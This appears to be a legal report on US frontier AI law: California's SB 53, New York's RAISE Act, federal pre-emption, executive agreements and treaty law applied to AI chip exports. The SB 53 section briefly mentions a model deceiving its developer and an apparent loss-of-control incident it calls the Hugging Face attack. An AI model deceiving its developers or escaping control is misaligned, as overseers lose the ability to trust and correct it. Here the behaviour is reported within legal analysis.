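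The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The state doesn't have to show that a statement would have affected a purchase, so the ban is easier to use than consumer law. According to a California Legislature analysis, each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and a company that fails to follow its own framework can also be penalized. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

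A company can weaken its framework without permission, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act also does not require independent audits. An earlier version would have required them from 2030, but the bill's supporters dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, though some cases in which a model deceives its developer also count, so it is doubtful that the Hugging Face attack qualified. On 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts to consider adding loss-of-control incidents like that attack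 to the definition, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). They are also considering whether independent organisations should verify developers' frameworks.

The first public dispute about a framework concerns OpenAI. In May 2026 it published a framework that said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and assign a risk tier for each. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found no such tiers in the published documents for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra and accuses OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had published assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says those did not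 cover loss of control.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish, with each new model, a summary of the assessments it made under its framework and their results. OpenAI may have broken its framework if it never assigned the tiers, or the duty to publish a summary if it assigned them but kept them private. OpenAI could reply that the older assessments did the same job under a different name, but that reply is weak for loss of control if those assessments did not cover it. The penalty for three violations would be at most $3 million, so it probably matters less than the possible damage to OpenAI's reputation and the use investors might make of a finding against it.

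The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the department is monitoring AI companies' compliance with state law. As of early December 2026, Bonta does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53. According to news reports, his November suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance.

### New York's RAISE Act

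New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. The act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so a company based in San Francisco must comply if New Yorkers can use its model.

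| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | More than $500 million a year | Same |
| Deadline for reporting most serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Registration | Not required | By 1 January 2027, for large developers |
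| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Under New York's RAISE Act, large developers must publish a safety framework, put it into practice and review it at least once a year (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The state's attorney general can sue a developer that fails to submit a required report or makes a false statement (Office of Governor Kathy Hochul, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*). A developer that tells the state it is following its published framework while its engineers ignore it would therefore risk a suit over both the false statement and the failure to follow the framework.

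New York has created an office in its Department of Financial Services to supervise developers. The office will review their frameworks with help from a new research centre at Binghamton University, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Its reviews may reveal broken promises that California would learn about only from a watchdog or a whistleblower. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, but nobody can violate the Act until it takes effect.

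### Whether Washington can displace the state laws

Congress can pre-empt state law expressly, in a statute, or by implication. Pre-emption is implied if Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states, if a company cannot obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs Congress's aims. Every form of pre-emption requires valid federal law. In *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum* (1988), oil companies argued that Puerto Rico could not control petrol prices because Congress had ended federal controls in favour of a free market. The Supreme Court disagreed, writing that there is "no federal pre-emption in vacuo".

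The Accord is only a pledge, so it leaves SB 53 and the RAISE Act in force. It also lacks foreign signatories, unlike the agreements that displaced a state law in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003).

SB 53 lets California accept a federal substitute for its rules on reporting incidents. The state may designate a federal law, regulation or "guidance document" with equivalent or stricter standards, and a developer can then choose to follow that instead. A developer that makes this choice and falls short of the federal standard violates California law, so a nonbinding federal document could become enforceable through state law. The Accord would not qualify because it contains no duty to report incidents.

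Trump's Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 tries to put pressure on the states by instructing the Justice Department, the Commerce Department, the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission to identify and challenge "onerous" state laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

The Justice Department set up its AI litigation task force in January 2026. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that the task force's existence does not change what AI companies have to do. To block a state law, the task force must find a legal ground and persuade a judge. In April, xAI sued to block a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit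 Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). That argument would not easily transfer to SB 53, which has no provisions on race or sex.

Colorado replaced the law in May before any court had ruled, so the case set no precedent. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". It is hard to know how much the lawsuits contributed to the change, but even a weak legal threat can influence a legislature.

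The order also directs the Commerce Department to deny some federal broadband money to states with onerous AI laws. The money comes from a $42.5 billion programme that Congress created to extend internet access, and Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the condition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The government would need to show that Congress authorised the condition. In *San Francisco v. Trump*, the Ninth Circuit had already rejected a similar attempt to withhold grants without authority from Congress. Even if the condition were lawful, the state law would remain in force, because a state could refuse the money.

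The FTC voted 2–0 on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, federal law would implicitly pre-empt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law. Congress can give an agency power to pre-empt through regulations, but a policy statement is only the agency's view of existing law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's view that its drug labelling rules blocked certain state lawsuits. The FTC's theory also fits SB 53 badly, because SB 53 requires companies to tell the truth about their safety practices. A federal ban on deception might conflict with a state law that made a company deceive people.

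Congress could pre-empt these laws, including SB 53, but has so far declined. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). States, unlike a president, do not need permission from Congress to regulate business, so their laws stand unless Congress pre-empts them.

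In March 2026 the White House (2026) asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which suggests the administration knew it needed a statute. It also recommended leaving in place general state laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers. The proposal might have ended much of SB 53 while still letting California sue OpenAI for deception.

As introduced, the main bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to displace only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take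 control in January, which makes Trahan's version more likely to advance, though Trump could veto it.

No court appears to have held that federal law pre-empts SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In September 2026 a federal judge refused xAI's request to block a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, mainly because the company had waited too long to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI had challenged the ban on free-speech grounds and has appealed.

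A First Amendment challenge may threaten SB 53 more than pre-emption does. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. California can reply that SB 53 requires developers to disclose facts about their own products, not their views on controversial subjects. That distinction seems sound for a report of test results, but it is weaker for the parts of a framework in which a company must explain what it considers a catastrophic danger.

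### A signatory misses the auditor deadline

Suppose one of the six signatories, a large developer under both state laws, has no external auditor on 1 January 2027. It interviewed two firms in December but could not agree on terms. On these facts alone, the company has broken the Accord but probably hasn't broken any law. The table shows what else would have to be true for each law to apply.

| Law | Additional facts needed | Possible result |
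|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | The company never meant to hire an auditor, or told customers in January that it had one | An order to stop, but probably no fine |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Similar false claims to Californians | A court order and up to $2,500 per violation |
| Rule 10b-5 | The company knowingly or recklessly misled investors, who lost money when the truth came out | Damages |
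| Section 11 | A prospectus wrongly said that the company had an auditor | Damages without proof of intent |
| False Claims Act | A federal contract required an auditor, and the company hid that it had none when it asked for payment | Three times the government's loss, plus penalties |
| Delaware law on directors' duties | Directors knew that the lack of an auditor broke a law and did nothing | Damages paid to the company |
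| SB 53 | The company's framework promised an external audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The company made a false statement about the auditor in a required filing | Up to $1 million for a first violation |

The company's own framework could matter more than the Accord. If the company commits in its framework to an outside audit of every frontier model before release, then releases two models in January without one, California could seek up to $2 million. The company could avoid this by changing the framework before the releases and publishing its reasons, although investors and customers would then see that it had lowered its standards.

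The company could also publish a notice on 1 January saying that it had missed the date and expected to appoint an auditor in March. That would make most deception claims about the period after the notice very difficult, provided the March estimate was honest. Staying silent is riskier. A company generally has no duty to announce every broken promise, but silence can make an earlier statement misleading, for example if the company still claimed on its website that outside auditors were checking its models.

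Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires independent safety audits, according to The Paypers. Once that requirement applies, a developer covered by the law will need an auditor regardless of what it says about the matter or whether it signed the Accord.

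## Agreements with foreign governments under United States law

Unlike the Accord, a president's agreement with a foreign government can sometimes override a state law, but it is much less likely to override a federal statute, such as the one that authorizes export controls on AI chips. The outcome depends mainly on who approved the agreement and whether the governments meant it to be binding.

### The forms an agreement can take

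*International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the ways the United States makes commitments to other countries. Three matter most for binding agreements.

- **Treaty.** The President negotiates it, two-thirds of the Senate approves it, and the President then ratifies it. Presidents have generally used treaties for defence alliances and arms control.
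- **Agreement approved by Congress.** Both chambers pass an ordinary statute that authorises the agreement in advance or approves it afterwards. The CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, authorises agreements that let police in one country obtain electronic data held by companies in another.
- **Sole executive agreement.** The President relies on constitutional powers alone. The 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War took this form.

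A president can also make an executive agreement under an existing treaty, for instance to settle the rules for a military base. More than 90% of American international agreements are executive agreements. According to the American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, the prevailing view is that Congress can approve by statute anything the Senate could approve as a treaty. No court has held that it can. When opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement argued that it should have been a treaty, a federal appeals court held in 2001 that judges could not decide the question.

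Governments also sign non-binding instruments, which may matter politically but change nobody's legal duties. The table shows what usually happens when each form conflicts with other American law.

| | Earlier federal statute | Later federal statute | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Treaty prevails | Statute prevails | Treaty prevails |
| Agreement approved by Congress | Agreement prevails | Statute prevails | Agreement prevails |
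| Sole executive agreement | Statute usually prevails | Statute usually prevails | Agreement can prevail |
| Non-binding instrument | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The table assumes that the binding agreements are self-executing, meaning that American courts can apply them without further legislation. Many are not.

Courts treat self-executing treaties and agreements approved by Congress as equal to statutes, so when two of these conflict they apply the newer one, under what is called the later-in-time rule. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Cook v. United States* (1933), after the Coast Guard seized the British boat *Mazel Tov* with a cargo of liquor 11.5 miles off Massachusetts. A 1922 statute allowed searches up to 12 miles out, but a 1924 treaty with Britain let American officers board British boats only within an hour's sailing of the coast, which for the *Mazel Tov* was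 at most 10 miles. The Court held that the treaty had overridden the statute. Congress had re-enacted the statute in 1930, but the Court held that this did not override the treaty because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to.

Courts look for ways to avoid conflicts between statutes and agreements with foreign governments. In *Weinberger v. Rossi* (1982), a statute banned discrimination against Americans in hiring at overseas military bases unless a "treaty" allowed it. The Supreme Court read "treaty" to include executive agreements, which left in force an agreement giving Filipinos preference for jobs at U.S. bases in the Philippines.

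### Potatoes from Canada

The main authority on sole executive agreements that conflict with statutes is a case about potato imports from Canada. In 1948 the federal government had to buy any American potatoes that farmers could not sell at 90% of a target price. Canadian potatoes were cheaper, so each sack imported for eating was likely to leave the government with another American sack to buy. Congress had anticipated this problem in the Agricultural Act of 1948, which let the President limit imports after the Tariff Commission had held a hearing and reported to him, but did not let him cut them below half their level in an earlier representative period.

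The State Department ignored this procedure and exchanged letters with the Canadian ambassador. Canada agreed to block exports of eating potatoes and to allow exports of seed potatoes only if the American buyer promised not to divert them for food. In return, the United States promised not to impose quotas or fees on the seed potatoes. Guy W. Capps, Inc., a Virginia company, then bought 48,544 hundred-pound bags of Canadian seed potatoes, telegraphed the exporter that they were for planting, and sold them to a subsidiary of the A&P grocery chain. The government sued Capps for about $150,000, claiming that the potatoes had been sold as food.

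In *United States v. Guy W. Capps, Inc.* (1953), the Fourth Circuit thought Capps had probably broken its promise but ruled for the company anyway. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress had said how to limit potato imports. Chief Judge John Parker wrote that the executive "may not by-pass congressional limitations" by having a foreign government restrict the trade from its side. The agreement was therefore void, and so was the promise Capps had made because of it. The court added that the government could not sue for this sort of damage without permission from Congress.

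Capps won again in the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Guy W. Capps, Inc.* (1955), but on a much narrower ground. The justices found no proof that the company had broken its promise. It had sold labelled seed potatoes, in planting season, to a firm that normally dealt in them. The main evidence that anyone had eaten them was a sale of ten pounds to two women who appeared to be housewives. The Court expressly declined to consider whether the agreement was valid.

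*Capps* is a respected appeals court decision, but the Supreme Court has never endorsed it. Its reach is somewhat uncertain because Parker left open what a president could do about trade if Congress had not acted at all. The decision therefore applies most clearly to an agreement that evades a procedure in a statute.

In *Consumers Union v. Kissinger*, the 1974 steel case, the diplomats won because nobody could enforce the import limits they had arranged. In *Capps*, by contrast, the government had gone to court to enforce the deal. A promise with no legal force is therefore legally safer for a president who wants to avoid the statute, but it is of little use to a foreign government that wants a guarantee.

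### Whether a sole agreement can ever override a statute

Richard and Bette Swearingen worked for the Panama Canal Commission, an American agency, in 1979. An agreement that accompanied the Panama Canal Treaty said that the Commission's American employees "shall be exempt from any taxes" on their pay, so the Swearingens sought a $4,982 tax refund from the US government. In *Swearingen v. United States* (1983), a federal district judge in Colorado assumed that their reading of the agreement was correct but still ruled against them, because the Internal Revenue Code taxed "all income" and an executive agreement could not override an earlier act of Congress.

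Lawyers often cite *Swearingen* alongside *Capps*, but it is a weaker precedent because the Senate had approved a treaty that referred to the tax agreement. The agreement was therefore arguably not a sole executive agreement. Mulligan treats agreements made under a treaty as equal to federal statutes.

Another court soon disagreed with *Swearingen*. In the U.S. Claims Court's *Coplin v. United States*, Chief Judge Alex Kozinski considered the same tax clause in 1984 and wrote that executive agreements "supersede prior United States law" that is inconsistent with them. He was surprised that the government argued its own President had exceeded his powers. But he relied heavily on senators having seen the tax agreement before they approved the treaty. An appeals court reversed his decision, and in 1986 the U.S. Supreme Court settled the dispute by interpreting the clause to cover only Panamanian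 taxes. The Court found it implausible that the clause also exempted the employees from American tax on their bank interest at home and their inheritances, as their reading implied. The ruling left the conflict between *Swearingen* and *Coplin* unresolved.

A minority of lawyers still argue that some sole agreements can override statutes. They reason that if the Constitution lets the President make a particular agreement alone, that agreement is as much federal law as a statute is. The Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Pink* (1942) has a passage to that effect. Mulligan accepts that a sole agreement could prevail over an existing statute if it falls within the President's own powers, or if Congress has long tolerated agreements of that kind.

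Courts have been reluctant to let an executive agreement override a federal statute, mainly because the President could then repeal alone a law that needed both chambers of Congress to pass. *Pink* concerned state law, so the passage is poor support for overriding a federal statute. The argument for override is strongest for powers that belong to the President alone, such as recognising foreign governments, but there the Constitution already defeats a conflicting statute, with or without an agreement. It is weakest for matters such as trade in AI chips, because the Constitution expressly gives Congress power over foreign commerce.

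### What sole agreements have achieved

Courts have been more willing to enforce sole executive agreements against state law. When Franklin Roosevelt recognised the Soviet Union in 1933, the Soviet government assigned to the United States its claims to Russian property in America, including assets it had taken from private companies. In *United States v. Belmont* (1937), a New York banker's estate held money that had belonged to a Russian metal company. Lower courts rejected the federal government's claim to the money because New York's policy was not to honour such confiscations. Justia's *The Domestic Obligation of Executive Agreements* recounts that the Supreme Court reversed them, reasoning that the President could make this agreement as the "sole organ" of international relations. In *Pink*, the Court applied the same agreement to the assets of a Russian insurance company's New York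 branch and let the federal government take them ahead of the company's foreign creditors.

*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) went further. California required insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs make claims. President Bill Clinton had meanwhile agreed with Germany that a foundation worth 10 billion marks would handle such claims, and promised to try to persuade the states to defer to it. The agreement did not expressly override California's law, but the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the law had to yield because it interfered with the President's policy. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected in dissent that the agreement did not even mention disclosure laws.

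A president who promised another country that American states would not regulate frontier models could cite *Garamendi* to argue that the agreement overrides California's SB 53. The argument would have some basis because the agreement would be with a foreign government, but the Court has since described *Garamendi* and its predecessors as cases about settling claims, which presidents have done by executive agreement since 1799. SB 53 deals with the safety of products sold today, a traditional subject of state law, and no similar history supports displacing such laws through diplomacy.

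*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) is the closest the Supreme Court has come to letting an executive agreement change federal law. To free the American hostages in Tehran, Jimmy Carter agreed to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. One of the lawsuits was brought by Dames & Moore, an engineering firm seeking about $3.4 million for work on a nuclear power project. The Court found that an emergency statute authorised the President to release frozen Iranian assets, but no statute specifically authorised him to suspend the lawsuits. It upheld the suspension anyway, because Congress had known for decades that presidents settled claims this way and had passed laws that accommodated the practice.

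The Court stressed that its decision was narrow, and it left the company free to seek compensation from the US government. A president who promised AI chips to a foreign state could not easily rely on that decision, because Congress has passed a detailed statute on export licences and has not accepted a practice of presidents granting them through sole executive agreements.

### Duties that American courts will not enforce

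An agreement can bind the United States under international law without being enforceable in American courts. In *Medellín v. Texas*, Houston police had arrested José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, over the murders of two teenage girls but had not told him he could contact his consulate, although a treaty required them to. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that the United States had to review his conviction and those of 50 other Mexicans.

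In *Medellín v. Texas*, no justice disputed that international law required the United States to comply with the International Court of Justice's judgment. But under the United Nations Charter, a member "undertakes to comply" with that court's decisions, and six justices read this as a promise of future government action, which American courts could not enforce without legislation. George W. Bush's memorandum telling state courts to comply did not make the judgment enforceable, because the power to turn such a duty into domestic law belongs to Congress. The Court also confined *Dames & Moore* to a "narrow set of circumstances". Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, which put the United States in breach of its obligation.

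If an AI treaty used similar wording, such as that the United States "undertakes" to ensure that developers test their models before release, OpenAI would probably have no duty to test anything until Congress passed a law. Lower courts have also suggested that a treaty cannot by itself create a crime or spend federal money, so a testing regime with criminal penalties or federal funding would need legislation whatever the treaty's wording.

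### What the government must report

Since 1972 the Case-Zablocki Act has required the State Department to send Congress the text of executive agreements. Congress substantially expanded the Act in a defence bill, effective September 2023. According to Mulligan, the Secretary of State must now report every month on new agreements, provide their texts, and identify the legal authority for each, including the specific section of any statute relied on. If the government relies on the President's constitutional powers, it must explain why. The department must also publish this material within 120 days after an agreement takes effect, with exceptions for classified information and some military and aid agreements.

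The expanded Act also requires the State Department, for the first time, to report non-binding instruments that could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or that a senior member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee asks about in writing. The other party does not have to be a government. A testing agreement between the Commerce Department and a foreign AI developer might qualify if it were important enough, but the Accord would not, because its signatories are American.

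The reporting requirement has a large gap for instruments that rest on the powers of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. A president could perhaps avoid reporting a non-binding promise about military AI by making it through the Pentagon. The requirement does cover oral agreements, because officials must write them down.

Reporting a promise doesn't make it binding, and Congress did not void agreements that go unreported. To enforce reporting, the Act relies mostly on audits by the Government Accountability Office and on officials reporting lapses within the State Department. The statement of legal authority is probably the most useful part of a report for a lawyer classifying an AI deal. If the government cites no statute for a promise about exports, there is good reason to doubt that the promise can bind anyone.

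### The AI deals of 2025 and 2026

The Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain is non-binding. Its text, which the White House published as the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom, "is not intended to constitute or create any legally binding obligations". It refers to the two governments as "Participants" rather than parties, and describes almost all their plans as things they "intend" to do, including closer work between CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute on measuring what advanced models can do. The memorandum commits neither side to spend money, and cooperation has to stay within "applicable national legislation".

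The deal has also been easy to suspend. In December 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, announced that work would not resume until Britain made "substantial progress" in separate trade talks, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. Either government could formally leave with 180 days' notice, but the United States didn't need to leave to stop the work. Under the memorandum, the deal becomes operative "alongside substantive progress" on the trade agreement, so American officials could say that this condition had not been met. Britain would have had no legal claim even without that wording.

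By February 2026 officials had resumed tentative talks on nuclear projects (CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*). Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, described the revival in late October as partial and the deal's future as uncertain. Companies had abandoned some of the investments announced with the deal, and the two sides still disagreed about British online safety rules and a 2% tax on digital services. Washington has used the deal as leverage on both issues, which shows that a non-binding instrument can have considerable political influence, although Parliament would still have to change the British statutes on online safety and the tax.

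Japan signed its own deal in Tokyo on 28 October 2025. Under the heading "Legal Character", the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) says that it "does not create legally binding rights and obligations" under either country's law or international law. This clause is more thorough than the British one but has the same result. The Japanese deal took effect on signature and did not depend on trade talks. It, too, provides for cooperation with CAISI, in this case by Japan's AI Safety Institute. McKenzie's *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (2025) reports that South Korea signed a deal the same week, which is also not legally binding.

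In May 2026, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between The Government of the United States of America* (2026) with Sweden still used the British wording, but added that Swedish cooperation must be consistent with present and future European Union law. Sweden therefore did not promise to relax the EU's AI Act for American companies, and could not have relaxed it alone.

The Gulf arrangements are harder to classify because they combine diplomatic texts with export licences. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a framework for AI cooperation, with plans for a large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. That November, Saudi Arabia signed what the White House called a memorandum of understanding on AI. The labels "framework" and "memorandum of understanding" do not settle whether either text binds the governments, but neither text could replace a licence.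 Also in November, the Commerce Department authorised exports to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, each up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. The authorisations, issued under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), bind companies and do not give either Gulf government a right to more chips.

American understandings with China on AI have been even looser. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no agreement, and the White House announced the understanding in its summary of their meeting. Any understanding between Trump and Xi in 2026 would also be only political unless both governments showed they intended to be legally bound. A president's assurance to Xi does not change the export rules either. Nvidia still needed licences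 for the H200 after Trump announced that he had told Xi the company could sell it in China.

### A promise of licence-free chips

Suppose a president signs an agreement promising a Gulf state 100,000 advanced chips a year without requiring export licences, but Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules still require a licence for every shipment. Nvidia wants to know whether it can start shipping.

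If the agreement has a clause like the one in the British deal, it changes no law, and Nvidia would violate the export rules by relying on it.

Even if the text is a binding sole executive agreement, it would almost certainly not license Nvidia's shipments, because the President would be regulating foreign commerce by a route that Congress did not provide, as the State Department did in *Capps*. If prosecutors charged Nvidia over a shipment, the company might argue that punishing it for relying on the President's public assurance was unfair. Courts have occasionally accepted that defence for past conduct, but it would not entitle Nvidia to make further shipments.

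The President could still keep most of the promise lawfully. ECRA gives the executive branch wide discretion over which chips need a licence and for which countries. He could tell BIS to write an exception for the Gulf state, and BIS could act quickly because Congress has exempted it from the usual requirement to consult the public on new rules. Nvidia's permission to ship would then come from ECRA and the new rule, and a later president could withdraw it by having BIS change the rule again.

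That route is unavailable if the statute itself requires the licence. ECRA requires one for goods that could contribute significantly to the military power of a government that the Secretary of State has found to have repeatedly supported terrorism. BIS could not write an exception to that requirement, and the President could not waive it by sole agreement. The President would need Congress to change the law or approve the agreement, or two-thirds of the Senate to approve a self-executing treaty. In a loose precedent from defence exports, George W. Bush signed treaties with Britain and Australia in 2007 to let their companies receive many American military goods without individual licences. The Senate approved the treaties in 2010.

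Congress could override the promise even after approving it. Suppose Congress approved the chip agreement in 2027 and then, in 2029, passed a statute clearly requiring a licence for every advanced chip sent to the Gulf. Under the later-in-time rule, American courts would apply the 2029 statute, and Nvidia could no longer ship the chips without licences, even if the agreement still bound the United States under international law.

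## Treaty law and the rules of other legal systems

A country can follow its own law and break international law with the same act. If an American court follows the later-in-time rule and applies a new statute over an older, conflicting treaty, the foreign government still has a claim against the United States. Faced with the same kind of conflict at home, a French or Dutch judge might refuse to apply the new statute.

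### Why a country's own law is no excuse

Most of the rules on agreements between states come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). It took effect in 1980 and had 118 parties in February 2026, according to the online encyclopedia article of the same name. Under article 27, a party may not use its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. Otherwise a government could escape a treaty by having its legislature pass a contrary statute.

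Article 27 does not invalidate the statute. Texas could execute José Medellín under American law even though doing so put the United States in breach of a treaty. The other country can demand compensation from the breaching country as a whole, or suspend its own obligations if the breach is serious enough.

Article 46 contains a narrow exception for a state whose consent to a treaty violated its own rules on who may make treaties. The rule must be of fundamental importance, and the violation must be "manifest", meaning obvious to any state following normal practice and acting in good faith.

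Nigeria tried to use this exception against Cameroon. On 1 June 1975 the two heads of state signed a declaration at Maroua that extended the sea boundary between their countries. Nigerian officers overthrew their leader, Yakubu Gowon, eight weeks later, and Nigeria eventually rejected the extended boundary. Its lawyers argued that Gowon had needed the approval of the Supreme Military Council, which never gave it, and that Cameroon should have known this.

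The International Court of Justice (2002) agreed that rules on who may sign treaties are fundamental, but still held Nigeria to the declaration. A limit on a head of state's power is manifest only if the state has at least properly publicised it, and governments have no general duty to follow constitutional changes in other countries. Under article 7, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers represent their countries without having to prove their authority. Since even a neighbour with a long shared border could rely on Gowon's signature, most governments can probably rely on most presidents' signatures.

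The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but has never ratified it. The State Department accepts many of its provisions as customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. Lawyers generally count article 27 among those provisions. Article 46 was one of the obstacles to approval in the Senate. In 1972 the Foreign Relations Committee wanted to attach a statement that no treaty could bind the country without approval from the Senate or Congress. The State Department objected because the statement would have cast doubt on agreements that presidents make alone.

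Suppose a president signed a binding agreement promising a Gulf state AI chips without export licences, and BIS still required licences. The United States might argue that the president had no power to make a promise contrary to ECRA. That argument would probably fail, partly because ECRA regulates exports and does not say who may make treaties. Presidents also make so many agreements without the Senate that a foreign ministry could not easily tell that this one exceeded the president's authority. The argument would be stronger if a president tried to conclude an agreement like the North Atlantic Treaty without the Senate. The American Law Institute suggested in its 1987 restatement of foreign relations law that the lack of authority might then be manifest.

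### Telling a treaty from a political declaration

The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". Governments can therefore make a treaty without calling it one, and sometimes without intending to.

In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed the minutes of a meeting in Doha about a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain over islands and sea boundaries. According to the minutes, Saudi Arabia would continue mediating until May 1991, and then the parties could take the dispute to the International Court of Justice. Qatar did so in July 1991. Bahrain's foreign minister protested that he had never thought he was signing a binding agreement.

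In *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice sided with Qatar and held that minutes signed by the two countries' ministers were an international agreement. According to the Court's summary, the minutes were an agreement because they listed commitments that both countries had accepted and did not merely record a discussion. The judges did not find it necessary to consider what the ministers had intended.

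This looks inconsistent with the State Department's rule that the parties must intend to be bound, but the two approaches usually lead to the same result, because a court infers intention from the words and circumstances and gives little weight to what a minister says later. The results can differ when officials sign a firmly worded text that they privately regard as political.

A document called a "memorandum of understanding" can still be a binding treaty. In 2009 Kenya and Somalia signed one about their claims to the seabed. The International Court of Justice treated it as a treaty in 2017, noting that it had a clause on when it would enter into force and that Kenya had registered it with the United Nations. Somalia objected that its parliament had rejected the memorandum. The Court replied that Somalia's minister had written authority to sign and that Kenya had no reason to think his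 signature was insufficient.

The Technology Prosperity Deals with Britain and Japan also have clauses on when they take effect, but their express disclaimers almost certainly prevent them from being binding. Without the disclaimers, a lawyer could make a respectable case that parts of them were.

### When one country's promise binds it

A state can also bind itself without an agreement. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. During 1974 the French president and his ministers publicly announced several times that this would be the last year of such tests. The International Court of Justice held, by nine votes to six, that these announcements legally bound France, so the court had nothing left to decide. The promise was binding because France had made it publicly and with an intention to be bound, even though France had received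 nothing in return and no other country had accepted the promise.

The International Court of Justice has read states' unilateral promises narrowly. In 1986 it declined to bind Mali to its president's remark, in a press interview, that he would accept a commission's ruling on the border with Burkina Faso. The Court reasoned that the two countries could easily have signed an agreement if they had wanted one. When France planned underground nuclear tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen its earlier case against France, but the Court refused because that case had concerned tests in the atmosphere.

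The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out guiding principles on these declarations in 2006. They are not themselves a treaty, but they summarise the cases well:

- The state must make the declaration publicly and show that it intends to be bound.
- The speaker must have authority. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers always do, and other officials may within their own fields.
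- The terms must be clear and specific, and a court resolves doubts in favour of a smaller obligation.
- A state cannot impose duties on other states this way unless they accept them.
- A state may not revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. Whether others have relied on it is one of the relevant considerations.

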